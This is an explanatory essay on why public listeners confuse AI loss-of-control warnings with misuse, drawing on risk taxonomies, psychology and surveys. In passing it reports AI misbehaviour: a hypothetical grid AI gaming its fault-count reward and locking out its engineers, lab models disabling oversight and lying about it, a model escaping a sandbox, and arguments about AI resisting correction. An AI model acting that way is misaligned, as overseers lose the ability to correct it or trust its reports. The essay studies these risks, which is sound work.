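# Why warnings about losing control of AI are heard as warnings about misuse

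## What separates loss of control from misuse and accidents

AI researchers use "loss of control" to mean a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, and harm results that nobody intended. The worry is about as old as computing. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all voiced it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review by a large international group of experts. Some researchers now warn that a system much more capable than today's could cause an existential catastrophe this way, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

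Some people who warn about losing control of AI describe a puzzling response. When they talk about a machine that its own makers cannot stop, their listeners bring up terrorists, hostile states or weapons. Nobody has established how often this happens. This response does not prove that the listener misunderstood, since someone can understand the warning and fear terrorists more. Distinguishing that listener from one who misunderstood requires some definitions.

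*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) observed that policy discussion had settled on two categories of risk, misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm that a person, group or state deliberately causes with AI, such as a faked video meant to disrupt an election. An accident is harm that the people who built or ran the system did not intend, whether or not they were careless. The standard example is a self-driving car that misreads the road and crashes. Some researchers dislike the word "accident" because it can sound like an excuse.

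Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that dividing risks into misuse and accidents left too much out, because both categories focus on the "last step in a causal chain", either the person who abused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They added structural risk, which arises from incentives and competition among many actors rather than from one actor's malice or error. They suggested that when explaining an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off.

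Loss of control belongs on the accident side of this scheme. In a comment on David Krueger's post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggested asking whether the people who turned the system on wanted the harm to happen. If they did not, the harm was not misuse on their part.

"Accident" still covers two different things. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-authored, calls it misalignment when an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake when the system did not know that harm would follow. The paper uses "knowingly" in a very broad sense. Loss of control, in the sense that worries these researchers most, comes from misalignment.

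### One power failure, four causes

Suppose the electricity fails across a whole country one January evening and stays off for nine days. Hospital generators run out of fuel, water pumps stop, and several hundred people die. The blackout could have come about in four ways.

In one case, a criminal gang is extorting the grid company. The gang uses an AI model to find weaknesses in the software that runs the substations and to write code that exploits them. The model does exactly what its users ask. This is misuse, and the remedies all aim to block the gang's attack: training the model to refuse such requests, vetting customers, watching for suspicious use, guarding the model against theft, and repairing the substation software before the gang can exploit it.

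The country could also lose power with no gang involved, and without anyone attacking the grid or asking for a blackout. In this case, the grid company has handed the balancing of supply and demand to an AI system, which it trained by rewarding a low number of recorded faults. The engineers wanted the system to keep the lights on, but it learned to keep the fault count down. A district without power records no faults, so the system cuts power to districts. The engineers' attempts to overrule it are recorded as faults, so it cancels their access. By the time they reach the manual switches, the whole country is dark.

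That is a case of loss of control, where the system's "goal" is just the result its behaviour steadily steers towards. The system need not be conscious or bear anyone ill will. Researchers have seen this happen on a small scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which they trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another test, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. These are laboratory results, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, still rates current capabilities as insufficient for a full loss of control. The remedy lies in how developers train and check the system and in what they allow it to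 do, which here should not have included cancelling an engineer's access.

A malfunction could do the same damage. This time the company has trained the system well, but the system has no record that one transmission line is overdue for maintenance. It overloads the line, the line burns out, and the failure spreads across the network faster than anyone can react. The engineers switch the AI off at the first attempt, but the power is already out. (Shah and colleagues use an overloaded line as their example of a mistake, though theirs causes a more modest outage.) Ordinary safety engineering addresses such failures through more testing, gradual introduction, and an independent check on each command before it takes effect.

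In the last history, three firms sell grid software. Each has engineers who want another six months of testing and managers who expect the other two firms to sell without it, so all three cut the tests. The failure in January could be physically the same as in an earlier history, either in the overloaded line or in the system that counts faults. But firing the manager who approved the sale would have changed little, because a firm that waited would have lost the contract to one that didn't. A testing rule that bound all three firms would have helped, as would a law that made a blackout cost the seller more than the delay.

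Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a real case of this kind. After a self-driving Uber car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision software. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The crash was an accident if you look only at the last step, and better vision software would not have prevented it.

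Real events will often mix these causes, as Shah and colleagues stress. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Or the gang might order an AI to seize the grid for ransom and then find that it can't stop the AI. Rob Bensinger, another commenter under Krueger's post, would call the second case an accident because, he argues, it doesn't matter what you wanted to do with an AI if you can't achieve it. That seems right for the damage the gang never wanted, but the ransom attempt is still misuse.

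### A phrase with several meanings

The confusion arises partly because "loss of control" has no agreed definition. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) looked for one and found that existing definitions disagree. In some, there is no clear way to regain control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for recovery. The meanings vary even more outside AI. In defence documents, the phrase can refer to an adversary gaining control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon, so a retired officer who hears "loss of control of AI" and pictures a stolen weapon is using the phrase as his profession does.

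Even within AI, official usage of "loss of control" sometimes includes bad intent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows that someone might instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe people should have less control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes deliberate decisions to release highly autonomous systems. Listeners reportedly miss the narrower sense, in which nobody wanted the result.

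In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control itself as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They exclude goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising. On that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, as when fabricated evidence overwhelms a court. The households in all four versions of the blackout have lost control because they can no longer heat their homes.

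This definition is too broad to separate the four histories by itself, but Chin and colleagues also insist on asking who is in control, and at what level. That question separates the first two, because someone gets what they wanted when the gang attacks, and no human does when the system locks out its engineers.

### What the difference changes in policy

Keeping a model away from criminals does not help its developer control it. If a company guarded its system so well that no outsider ever touched it, the second blackout would still happen, because the company itself had put the system in place. A perfectly obedient model also offers no protection against a gang that can give it orders. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes the stronger claim that preventing misalignment and preventing misuse partly conflict, because some influential techniques for making AI systems follow human intentions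 plausibly make misuse easier.

The plan that Shah and colleagues set out uses monitoring and limits on access against both misuse and misalignment. The developer watches its customers to guard against misuse, but to guard against misalignment it treats the AI system itself as an untrusted insider, much as a bank might treat a clerk with access to the vault.

Lawmakers have begun to distinguish loss of control from misuse. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), as archived by AGORA, lists a model's evasion of its developer's control as a route to catastrophe, separate from expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction. It also requires large developers to manage the risks of models they use only internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Lawmakers concerned only with misuse by outsiders would have had little reason to add that requirement. According to a summary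 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU code requires developers always to assess loss of control, alongside weapons threats, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

The cause also matters during the emergency. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), an accidental loss of control calls for a quick automatic cut-off, like a circuit breaker, whereas an adversarial one calls for escalating measures. The adversary here is the AI system, though a newcomer could easily think it meant a foreign army.

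### Reinterpretation, re-ranking and rejection

A researcher might tell three people that a future AI system might pursue something nobody asked for, and that its developers might be unable to stop it.

One listener replies, "Yes, it's frightening what terrorists could do with that." This looks like reinterpretation, which means mistaking a warning about one danger for a warning about another. A second says, "I can see how it might get away from its own makers. I'm still more afraid of a dictator with one that works." This is re-ranking, where the listener understands the warning but thinks a different danger is more likely or more urgent. A third says, "I follow you, but it won't happen. Somebody would notice and switch it off." This is rejection, where the listener understands the warning but doesn't believe it.

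People who know the subject can reasonably reject the warning about loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that some experts think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Other informed people consider misuse the greater danger. *Misalignment or misuse?* cites two philosophers, Friederich and Yum, who argue that an aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most mental work) would create severe risks of misuse and probably catastrophe. They could not make this argument without understanding the warning, because it starts from the distinction between AI that obeys people and AI that doesn't. A member of the public can hold the same view for the simpler reason that criminals and dictators already exist and have a long record of doing harm.

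So a ranking alone is not evidence that people misheard the warning. A better test is to ask them what the researcher is warning about. They have reinterpreted the warning if they restate it with a human villain, or say the researcher only wants to keep AI out of the wrong hands. The evidence is clearer still if they change their account once somebody corrects them. Asking whether AI would be safe if no bad person ever had it doesn't settle the matter, because a "yes" could come from someone who misheard the warning or from someone who understood it but doesn't believe it.

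Someone who ranks misuse above loss of control restates the warning accurately and gives it some real chance of coming true, but considers misuse more likely or more pressing. Someone who rejects the warning also restates it accurately but puts the chance near zero, usually with a reason. The terrorist reply above is therefore only initial evidence of a misunderstanding, because the speaker may have understood the warning and changed the subject.

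### The survey terms

Most of the evidence about listeners comes from surveys, and the form of a question limits what its answers can show. If a pollster used a forced-choice question to ask whether people worry more about criminals using AI or AI acting on its own, 70 per cent might choose criminals. Those people might have understood the warning about loss of control but ranked misuse as the greater worry, rejected the warning, or never heard it. The result also wouldn't show how much more they worry about criminals, since someone who finds the two dangers almost equally alarming counts the same as someone who dismisses the second. Asking people to rate each danger separately would show that difference, but not what they think the researchers meant.

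An open-ended question such as "What are these researchers afraid of?" can show which danger people think a warning is about. Respondents answer in their own words, so they can mention a terrorist or a runaway machine without the question suggesting either. But their answers may be vague, and somebody then has to classify replies such as "it could get out of hand", which could refer to either danger.

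Wording also frames an issue, meaning that it makes some causes and remedies more prominent than others. The phrase "AI arms race" draws attention to rival states and makes getting ahead look like the answer, while a description of a machine that its builders cannot switch off draws attention to the builders. Researchers can measure a frame's effect with a survey experiment, in which they randomly give respondents different texts or questions and compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce must come from the wording.

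A useful experiment on the three replies would give half the respondents a standard warning and the other half the same warning plus a sentence saying that nobody involved wants the harm. Everyone would then explain in their own words what the warning was about. If far fewer people in the second group named terrorists, many in the first group had probably misread the warning. If about as many people in both groups named them, either most people had understood the warning from the start or the second group had not taken in the extra sentence, and the researchers would need to ask directly who in the scenario wanted the harm.

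## The view that listeners mistake one danger for another

Steven Byrnes described this confusion in the same comment under Krueger's post where he suggested asking what the people who turned the system on had wanted. Researchers find it obvious that they are worried about a catastrophe that nobody wanted. But newcomers, Byrnes wrote, sometimes seem to have an "extraordinarily strong prior", a belief they hold before hearing any argument, that talk of existential risk must be about deliberate killing. An unwanted catastrophe sounds to them like "weird sci-fi stuff", while a deliberate one sounds like "a real thing that could happen". By his account, they still think he means the deliberate one after he has insisted 25 times that he means the unwanted one.

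He doesn't explain how sensible people could miss the point 25 times, but one plausible explanation is that they think too well of the speaker to take her literally. Suppose an engineer tells her neighbour that AI might kill everyone. The neighbour thinks machines turn on their makers only in films. Because the engineer is plainly sane and knows the subject, he assumes she means something more sensible, such as terrorists using AI. When she protests that nobody would want this to happen, he takes her to mean that no decent person would. He would have understood the same words at once from someone he considered a crank, because he wouldn't have looked for a more sensible meaning.

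This account strengthens the view by explaining why correcting listeners might fail. It also makes reinterpretation harder to distinguish from rejection. The neighbour rejects the idea of a runaway machine so quickly that it never occurs to him that the engineer believes in one.

The comment is weak evidence, though. It reports one person's impression, Byrnes hedged it with "sometimes seem", and the 25 is surely a figure of speech. In the same thread, a commenter called lc described a similar and common "misconception", that the main risks come from bad actors who use AI to do evil. But that belief could also come from re-ranking. Krueger, replying to Byrnes, expected different mistakes. He thought that unless the speaker brought in structural risk, listeners would match the warning either to a film plot in which an AI spontaneously becomes conscious and goes rogue, or to "boring old robustness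 problems", meaning ordinary unreliable software. So even in one thread, people used to discussing the subject disagreed about what listeners hear.

Byrnes wanted to keep a term such as "accident" to prevent the confusion. Whether that would help depends on why listeners confuse the two dangers. Three ideas from psychology might explain it, though the experiments behind them did not involve warnings about AI.

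### Fitting AI into an old category

The social psychologist Serge Moscovici used "anchoring" for the way people make sense of something strange by placing it in a category they already have. (In research on judgement, the term instead means the pull of a first number on later estimates.) Moscovici's best-known case was psychoanalysis, which some of the French public understood as a kind of confession. The comparison helps, since both involve talking privately to someone trained to listen, but it may also lead people to expect psychoanalysis to deal with sin and forgiveness.

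Many people associate deadly technology with weapons. Guns, bombs and nerve gas nearly always do the most harm when somebody uses them on purpose, so a listener who compares AI to them will naturally ask who is going to use it. Someone who compares it to nuclear reactors would think of careless engineers instead. If anchoring explains the misunderstanding, what people hear in a warning should depend on what they already compare AI to. A researcher could easily test this by asking people for their comparison before giving the warning, but nobody seems to have done so.

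Listeners can also mistake the warning for one about a familiar danger other than weapons, such as unemployment. In 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal suggested to OpenAI's Sam Altman that Altman's warning about humanity's survival might have been about jobs.

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues tested a process closely related to anchoring, although they did not call it that. They randomly assigned 56 young adults, recruited in introductory social science classes, to watch one of two films. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief befriends his household robot. The other film, about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine, had no robot in a leading role. People who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what humanoid robots are, and the difference lasted at least two weeks. People with a clearer idea also tended to feel more connected to such robots,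 and those who felt more connected tended to be more willing to buy or use one.

One story can evidently give people a working idea of a machine they have never encountered. That is some support for anchoring, but the film gave viewers an idea they lacked, whereas Moscovici's claim is that people fit a new thing into a category they already have. The study also measured interest in owning a robot, not fear of losing control of one. The film itself is about misuse, since Frank teaches his robot to burgle houses.

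### Judging by what comes to mind

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which they called "availability". In an experiment they published in 1973, participants listened to a list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others reversed the sexes. When asked whether the list contained more men or more women, 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other participants wrote down the names they remembered, and on average they recalled about 12 of the 19 famous names and about 8 of the 20 others. People apparently thought there were more famous names because those names were easier to remember.

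News readers can remember hijacked airliners and hospitals locked by ransomware, but no machine has ever escaped its makers and killed a city. The availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge events as more likely when examples come easily to mind, therefore predicts that deliberate attacks will seem more likely than loss of control.

However, that would produce re-ranking. Availability can explain reinterpretation only if the listener also does what the neighbour did at dinner, when he worked out what the engineer must mean from his own sense of what is likely. Tversky and Kahneman's participants were counting names and didn't have to guess what anyone meant.

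If this view is right, and listeners miss the point because they have no real example of a machine escaping control, then real examples should help. One was available by the summer of 2026. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports how focus groups reacted to messages about AI risk. The story that worked best across sexes and ideologies included an OpenAI model that had escaped its "sandbox" (a closed test environment), hacked others and practised deception.

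The story began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, and listed humans causing catastrophic harm first among future problems. Its success is therefore weak evidence on whether the escape helped anyone imagine a catastrophe that no person set out to cause. The groups were also testing messages for their appeal, and people can like a message they have misunderstood. A better test would compare how people restate the same warning with and without the incident.

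### Harm that somebody meant

People also tend to see intended harm as worse than the same harm done by mistake. Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske showed this in 2013 by giving 80 participants a story about a chief executive whose bad investment cut his employees' pay. Some read that he had made a mistake, and others that he had done it on purpose to make the staff work harder for future profits. The employees lost the same amount in both versions, but when participants rated the damage from 0 to 100, those who thought it deliberate gave ratings 39 per cent higher, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

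A follow-up asked 55 people to estimate a dollar total instead of using the scale. Participants read about a town short of water, then watched a list of losses go by quickly on a screen, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for crops. The losses came to $2,862. People who thought nobody had intended the shortage estimated $2,753 on average. People who thought a man had diverted the river on purpose estimated $5,120. The exaggeration persisted when the researchers paid people to be accurate, according to *Intent to Harm* from the Association for Psychological Science.

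The two accounts disagree about what the comparison group read. Scientific American describes a man who diverted the river by accident, while the Association for Psychological Science describes a drought. The difference matters for AI because nobody is responsible for a drought, but a company that loses control of its own system has at least built it. The story about the chief executive is the closer parallel, since the same man causes the loss in both versions.

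Expertise doesn't seem to remove the effect. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* compared how judges, attorneys and people without legal training rated the severity of harms on a scale from 1 to 9. All three groups rated intentional harms as more severe than matched accidental ones. The judges and attorneys differed from the others mainly in rating accidental harm lower, so officials with legal training may be harder to interest in accidents.

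Ames and Fiske suggested that governments may spend too much on harms that feel highly intentional, such as terrorism, and too little on problems like malnutrition and global warming. If their result extends to AI, people will consider a deliberate catastrophe worse than an accidental one of equal size and will want more done to prevent it.

But the participants in these experiments understood what they read. Those who read that the investment was a mistake judged the loss to be smaller because they knew it was a mistake. So this evidence also favours re-ranking. It would support the misunderstanding view only if people also inferred from the size of a disaster that somebody must have intended it.

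Some related work hints that harm can make people see minds where they otherwise would not. In a study that Scientific American also describes, researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania had people read about a nurse who cut off food to a patient in a persistent vegetative state. Readers credited the patient with more awareness if the nurse had done it on purpose. The pattern also appeared when the victim was a robot or a corpse. However, these readers were judging the victim's mind, while the misunderstanding view depends on people inventing a mind for the culprit.

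Another reason to doubt that the Ames and Fiske effect carries over to the largest warnings is that ratings of human extinction have almost no room to rise. An estimate of $2,862 can easily go up, but extinction kills everyone whether or not somebody intended it, and a person who already rates that harm at 100 out of 100 can't rate it higher on learning that somebody did. If intent still matters at that scale, it may do so by changing how likely the disaster seems or how angry people feel about it. An experiment could test this by describing extinction with and without a culprit, whereas Ames and Fiske's experiments described pay cuts and water shortages.

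### The trouble with Skynet

The main objection to the misunderstanding view is that runaway machines are already familiar, because films have shown them to large audiences for decades. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic (2020)* cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of several AI films, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature (2018)* quotes a study in which researchers asked people what the term AI meant to them. Most described watching science fiction, and their examples included Skynet, the network that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and HAL, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

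If people fit new dangers to familiar ones and judge by what comes to mind, many should think of Skynet when they hear a warning about losing control of AI, and some evidently do. In 2026, *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk*, by a volunteer who had canvassed for politicians sympathetic to AI safety, reported that voters had become much more willing to discuss existential risk within about six months. In the discussion that followed, another participant said that ordinary people mainly ask whether AI will take their jobs and whether it will take over the world or "become Skynet". Neither question is about terrorists. These reports are anecdotes, like Byrnes's, but they count against the view that listeners mistake loss of control for misuse.

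A defender of the misunderstanding view can answer that people remember Skynet easily, but as fiction, so they don't expect a serious person to be warning about it. Byrnes's phrase "weird sci-fi stuff" fits this answer well. So does a finding by Rapp and colleagues, summarised by Appel and colleagues, that people use information from fantastical stories to answer questions about the real world, but less than they use information from more ordinary stories.

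A survey of 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 shows the same gap between what people picture and what they believe. In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022), 527 respondents chose killer robots from a list of images they might associate with AI. Only 228 said that AI could take over the world, while 624 said it could replace human jobs. The survey predates ChatGPT, so its numbers are out of date.

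The same survey gives little reason to think that films make people believe AI could take over the world. People who got their information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to say it could. Nader and colleagues do report a link between that belief and thinking that entertainment portrays AI realistically, but their counts suggest the link is weak. Among people who took a side on realism, 77 per cent of those who thought a takeover was possible found the portrayals realistic, compared with 71 per cent of those who didn't, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

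Experiments on weapons suggest the same thing. The security analyst Paul Scharre, quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018), wondered whether people would fear autonomous lethal machines at all if James Cameron had never made the *Terminator* films. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested a version of that question in a survey of 1,000 Americans and described the results in Good Authority. Half the sample gave their views on autonomous weapons after answering questions about which science fiction films and shows they had seen, and the other half gave their views first. The researchers also varied whether the survey called the weapons "killer robots".

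Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and more so if the film questions came first, but this held only for the most devoted fans. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words. These results are a reason to be cautious about blaming Hollywood for public opinion. They don't show how people hear a warning about AI escaping control, because an army that deploys an autonomous weapon intends it to kill.

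The defender's answer also has a drawback, which is that it lets the theory fit opposite replies. On this account, a listener who talks about terrorists has dismissed the films as fiction, and one who talks about Skynet has remembered them. The theory therefore needs a sharper test, which Carpenter and Young's design could supply. Researchers could remind half their participants of *The Terminator*, give everyone the same warning, and then ask who in the scenario wanted the harm. The reminder should lead more people to name a human villain if films make the runaway machine seem like something no serious person would worry about, and fewer if films simply make the idea easier to grasp.

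### Whether Skynet is the wrong idea

A listener who thinks of Skynet gets a good deal right. In the films, its builders wanted a defence system, but it started a nuclear war they did not want, and they failed to switch it off. That is loss of control by the definition used here. If asked, this listener would correctly say that no human wanted the catastrophe.

The mistake is about the machine's motive. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I (2016)* contrasts the malevolent Skynet with the work of serious authors, who emphasise that a superintelligent AI might be indifferent to people. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)* asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk, and one answered that people expect an AI to develop consciousness and try to eliminate humans, "like many movies".

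A person who expects a dangerous machine to wake up and hate us will see no danger in one that does neither. The system that blacked out a country to keep its fault count low had no feelings about the people in the hospitals, so an inspector looking for malice would have passed it. The film version also makes the warning easy to dismiss. Someone who hears "the computer will come to hate us" can fairly reply that computers don't hate anyone, but the researcher never claimed they would. A survey would probably count that person as rejecting the warning, even though they had misunderstood it.

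Still, people who know the films can imagine AI disasters that differ from their plots. Nader and colleagues also ran focus groups with film students, computer science students and university staff, and showed them clips from *Terminator 2*. Only one participant called doomsday scenarios realistic, and that person immediately rejected the film's version. The participant said a superintelligent AI would more likely be very clever in one way and "extremely stupid in another way", and would turn the world to ash by accident while trying to optimise some product. This is close to what researchers who warn about loss of control have in mind. One person on a university campus can't represent the public, but the clip evidently did not prevent this person from distinguishing that danger from the film's, and may have helped by giving them something to disagree with.

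Picturing Skynet is therefore a smaller mistake than picturing a terrorist. A researcher talking to someone who pictures Skynet only needs to correct the idea that the AI hates people. If the listener pictures a terrorist, the researcher has to correct their beliefs about who would cause the harm, why, and what should be done about it.

The canvassers' discussion includes another possible misreading, which may be the hardest to notice. A participant argued that most hostility to AI concerns its use by large companies, governments and employers, and that ordinary people take "loss of control" to mean their own lack of control over what those institutions do. If so, the phrase makes them think of powerful people whose AI works as intended. A canvasser had been pleased to find that voters would accept a line such as "we could lose control over it". But a voter who agrees with that line may be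 thinking of a machine that nobody can stop or of an employer who has started using AI, and the canvasser can't tell which from their agreement.

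## The view that listeners understand the warning but fear people more

Some people who answer a warning about runaway AI by talking about criminals or dictators have understood the warning. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, seems to be one. In 2016, faced with a scenario in which AI wipes out humanity, he asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he thought AI posed an existential risk, but mainly because of malicious use. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites both remarks. Schmidt had already considered and dismissed the runaway scenario, so ignorance of it can't explain his later fear of malicious use.

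Someone could arrive at Schmidt's later position from history alone. People have robbed, poisoned and bombed one another throughout recorded history, often using new technology, but there is no similar record of machines escaping human control. A person who estimates future dangers from past ones will therefore put misuse first. This reasoning relies on how often something has happened rather than how easily it comes to mind, so it differs from the availability heuristic. The record is still a poor guide to new dangers. In the spring of 1945 nobody had ever destroyed a city with a nuclear weapon, so anyone relying on the record would not have expected the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August.

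Human motives are also easier to believe in. Everyone knows why a gang might black out a country for ransom, but to expect an AI to do it unasked, a listener has to accept a longer argument. Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual version in five steps:

1. People fail to specify exactly what they want from an AI system.
2. The system seeks things that help with almost any goal, such as more resources and staying switched on.
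3. It improves itself until it is far more capable than people.
4. It resists when people try to correct it.
5. It succeeds, because it can outwit them.

If someone gives each of the five steps a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, the whole chain has a chance of about 17 per cent, even though each step seemed likely. This calculation can mislead, because misuse also takes several steps. The gang must get hold of a capable model, defeat its safeguards and break into the grid. An AI could also escape control without completing all five steps, as the imaginary grid system did when it locked out its engineers without ever improving itself. But someone who does the calculation and still ranks misuse as the greater risk has understood the warning.

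### The people behind the machine

In *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio make the fullest case for worrying about people instead of machines. They blame much of the fear of uncontrollable AI on two mistakes.

One mistake concerns the word "autonomy". On their account, a machine is autonomous if it decides what to do while running, based on the conditions it meets, without a person stepping in. A garden sprinkler with a humidity sensor is more autonomous in this sense than one on a timer. The public hears something closer to free will and imagines a machine with its own interests. The other mistake, which they call "sociotechnical blindness", is overlooking the people who fund, design, install and supervise an AI system.

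Johnson and Verdicchio accept that autonomous machines can surprise their owners. They say this happens because the owners don't know what input the machine received, and they argue that the program and the hardware limit the surprises. The owner of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, can't say where it will be in ten minutes but knows that it won't climb the walls. A Microsoft chatbot picked up racial slurs from Twitter users but didn't learn to use internet banking.

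Johnson and Verdicchio apply the same reasoning to a scenario by the researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a chess-playing robot kills the person trying to unplug it. In the scenario, the robot's goal of playing chess gives it no reason not to kill, and it can't play if it is switched off. They reply that a chess robot needs no weapon. To kill anyone, it would need sensors to find the victim, an arm to hold a knife and software to control the arm. They ask, "who put the knife in the hand of the robot?" In their view, releasing a machine that can hurt people is a human act, and the people who release it are responsible for what follows.

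Johnson and Verdicchio therefore prefer the misuse warning outright. They think a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, which they take to be about AI in the wrong hands, makes much more sense than fear of uncontrollable AI. They quote Omohundro at length, so they clearly knew what he was warning about. People still make versions of this argument. Sanguinetti (2026), in *We’re talking about AI all wrong*, urges people to think of AI as a tool that humans guide and not as an alien force.

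In *AI Anxiety*, Johnson and Verdicchio criticize Omohundro but accept that AI without adequate limits can go out of human control, and that this is already a real possibility for certain systems. They also expect that switching a system off will become more disruptive as people come to depend on it. Their advice is to "follow the humans", meaning that the public should watch whoever decides what to build and when it has been tested enough. Many researchers who warn about loss of control would give the same advice.

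### Why some Americans rejected the extinction statement

Most polls don't ask people for their reasons, but the research organisation Rethink Priorities did in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. The 2023 statement, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. It asked whether they agreed with the statement and had them explain why in their own words.

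Of these, 342 disagreed. One researcher sorted their explanations into themes, and a second reviewed the sorting and recoded the answers. An answer could count under several themes. The coders went by what people wrote, so "AI is nothing to worry about" did not count as denying that AI would cause extinction. Rethink Priorities did not divide the themes into re-ranking and rejection, but most fit one or the other.

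| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Type of reply |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities are more important | 36% | Re-ranking |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Rejection, though some feared other harms from AI |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Re-ranking or rejection, depending on the answer |
| AI will stay under our control | 8.8% | Rejection |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | Neither, taken alone |
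| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% | Rejection |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | Rejection |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | Rejection |

Many people in the largest group objected to the comparison with nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote, and another thought pandemics and wars over resources were much more realistic threats. The objection is reasonable, since nuclear weapons exist in large numbers and have already destroyed two cities. But as Rethink Priorities points out, someone can reject the comparison and still want action on AI. Other respondents brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Respondents below the median age of 30 were more likely than older ones to say that something else mattered more (43.3 per cent against 27.8 per cent).

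The "not yet" answers are harder to classify. Someone who thinks AI may become dangerous but that war is dangerous now ranks war above AI. Of those who disagreed, 7.9 per cent gave both reasons. But someone who sees no threat of extinction within a century has more or less rejected the warning.

Some people rejected the fear of losing control of AI because of what they believed about computers. One wrote that AI "will only do as programed", and another didn't understand why someone couldn't just shut the computer off. Others said AI was harmless because it had no emotions or consciousness. Like the listener who pictures Skynet, they were rejecting a claim researchers don't make. Only about ten people (2.9 per cent) called the fear science fiction, which is some evidence against Byrnes's idea that the warning sounds like science fiction to newcomers.

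The study shows that re-ranking is common, but the dangers people put first were mostly war, disease and climate change, not misuse of AI. None of the eight themes is about criminals or governments using AI. A few of the published answers fit the view exactly. One person saw "much more danger from governments around the world" using the technology on their own people than from a rogue AI. Another called AI a tool that people can use for harm. Rethink Priorities gives no count of such answers.

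The study also can't rule out that people reinterpreted the warning as one about misuse. The statement didn't say how AI would cause extinction, so someone who took it as a warning about terrorists with AI could easily have agreed with it. Rethink Priorities analysed only the reasons of people who disagreed. In an earlier survey by the same organisation, 59 per cent of Americans agreed and 26 per cent disagreed, so the analysis left out most of the people who might have misread the statement.

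The sample was also not representative, and Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know their real reasons for disagreeing. The answers are old, too. They date from 2023, judging by a respondent who mentioned writing a research paper about AI in 1984, "39 years" earlier, and another respondent took comfort from Siri's trouble with dictation.

### Tools and agents

The belief that AI does only what people tell it to is also common among experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. They rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers fell into two clusters.

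People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own (37 per cent of the whole sample agreed), that people can always turn AI off if it behaves badly (35 per cent) and that experts and others overstate catastrophic risks (43 per cent). People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control (51 per cent) and to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77 per cent).

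These clusters are patterns of correlation, and many experts don't fit neatly into either. If 43 per cent think catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 per cent think researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth of the sample must think both. Someone who takes loss of control seriously but ranks it below other dangers could consistently hold both views.

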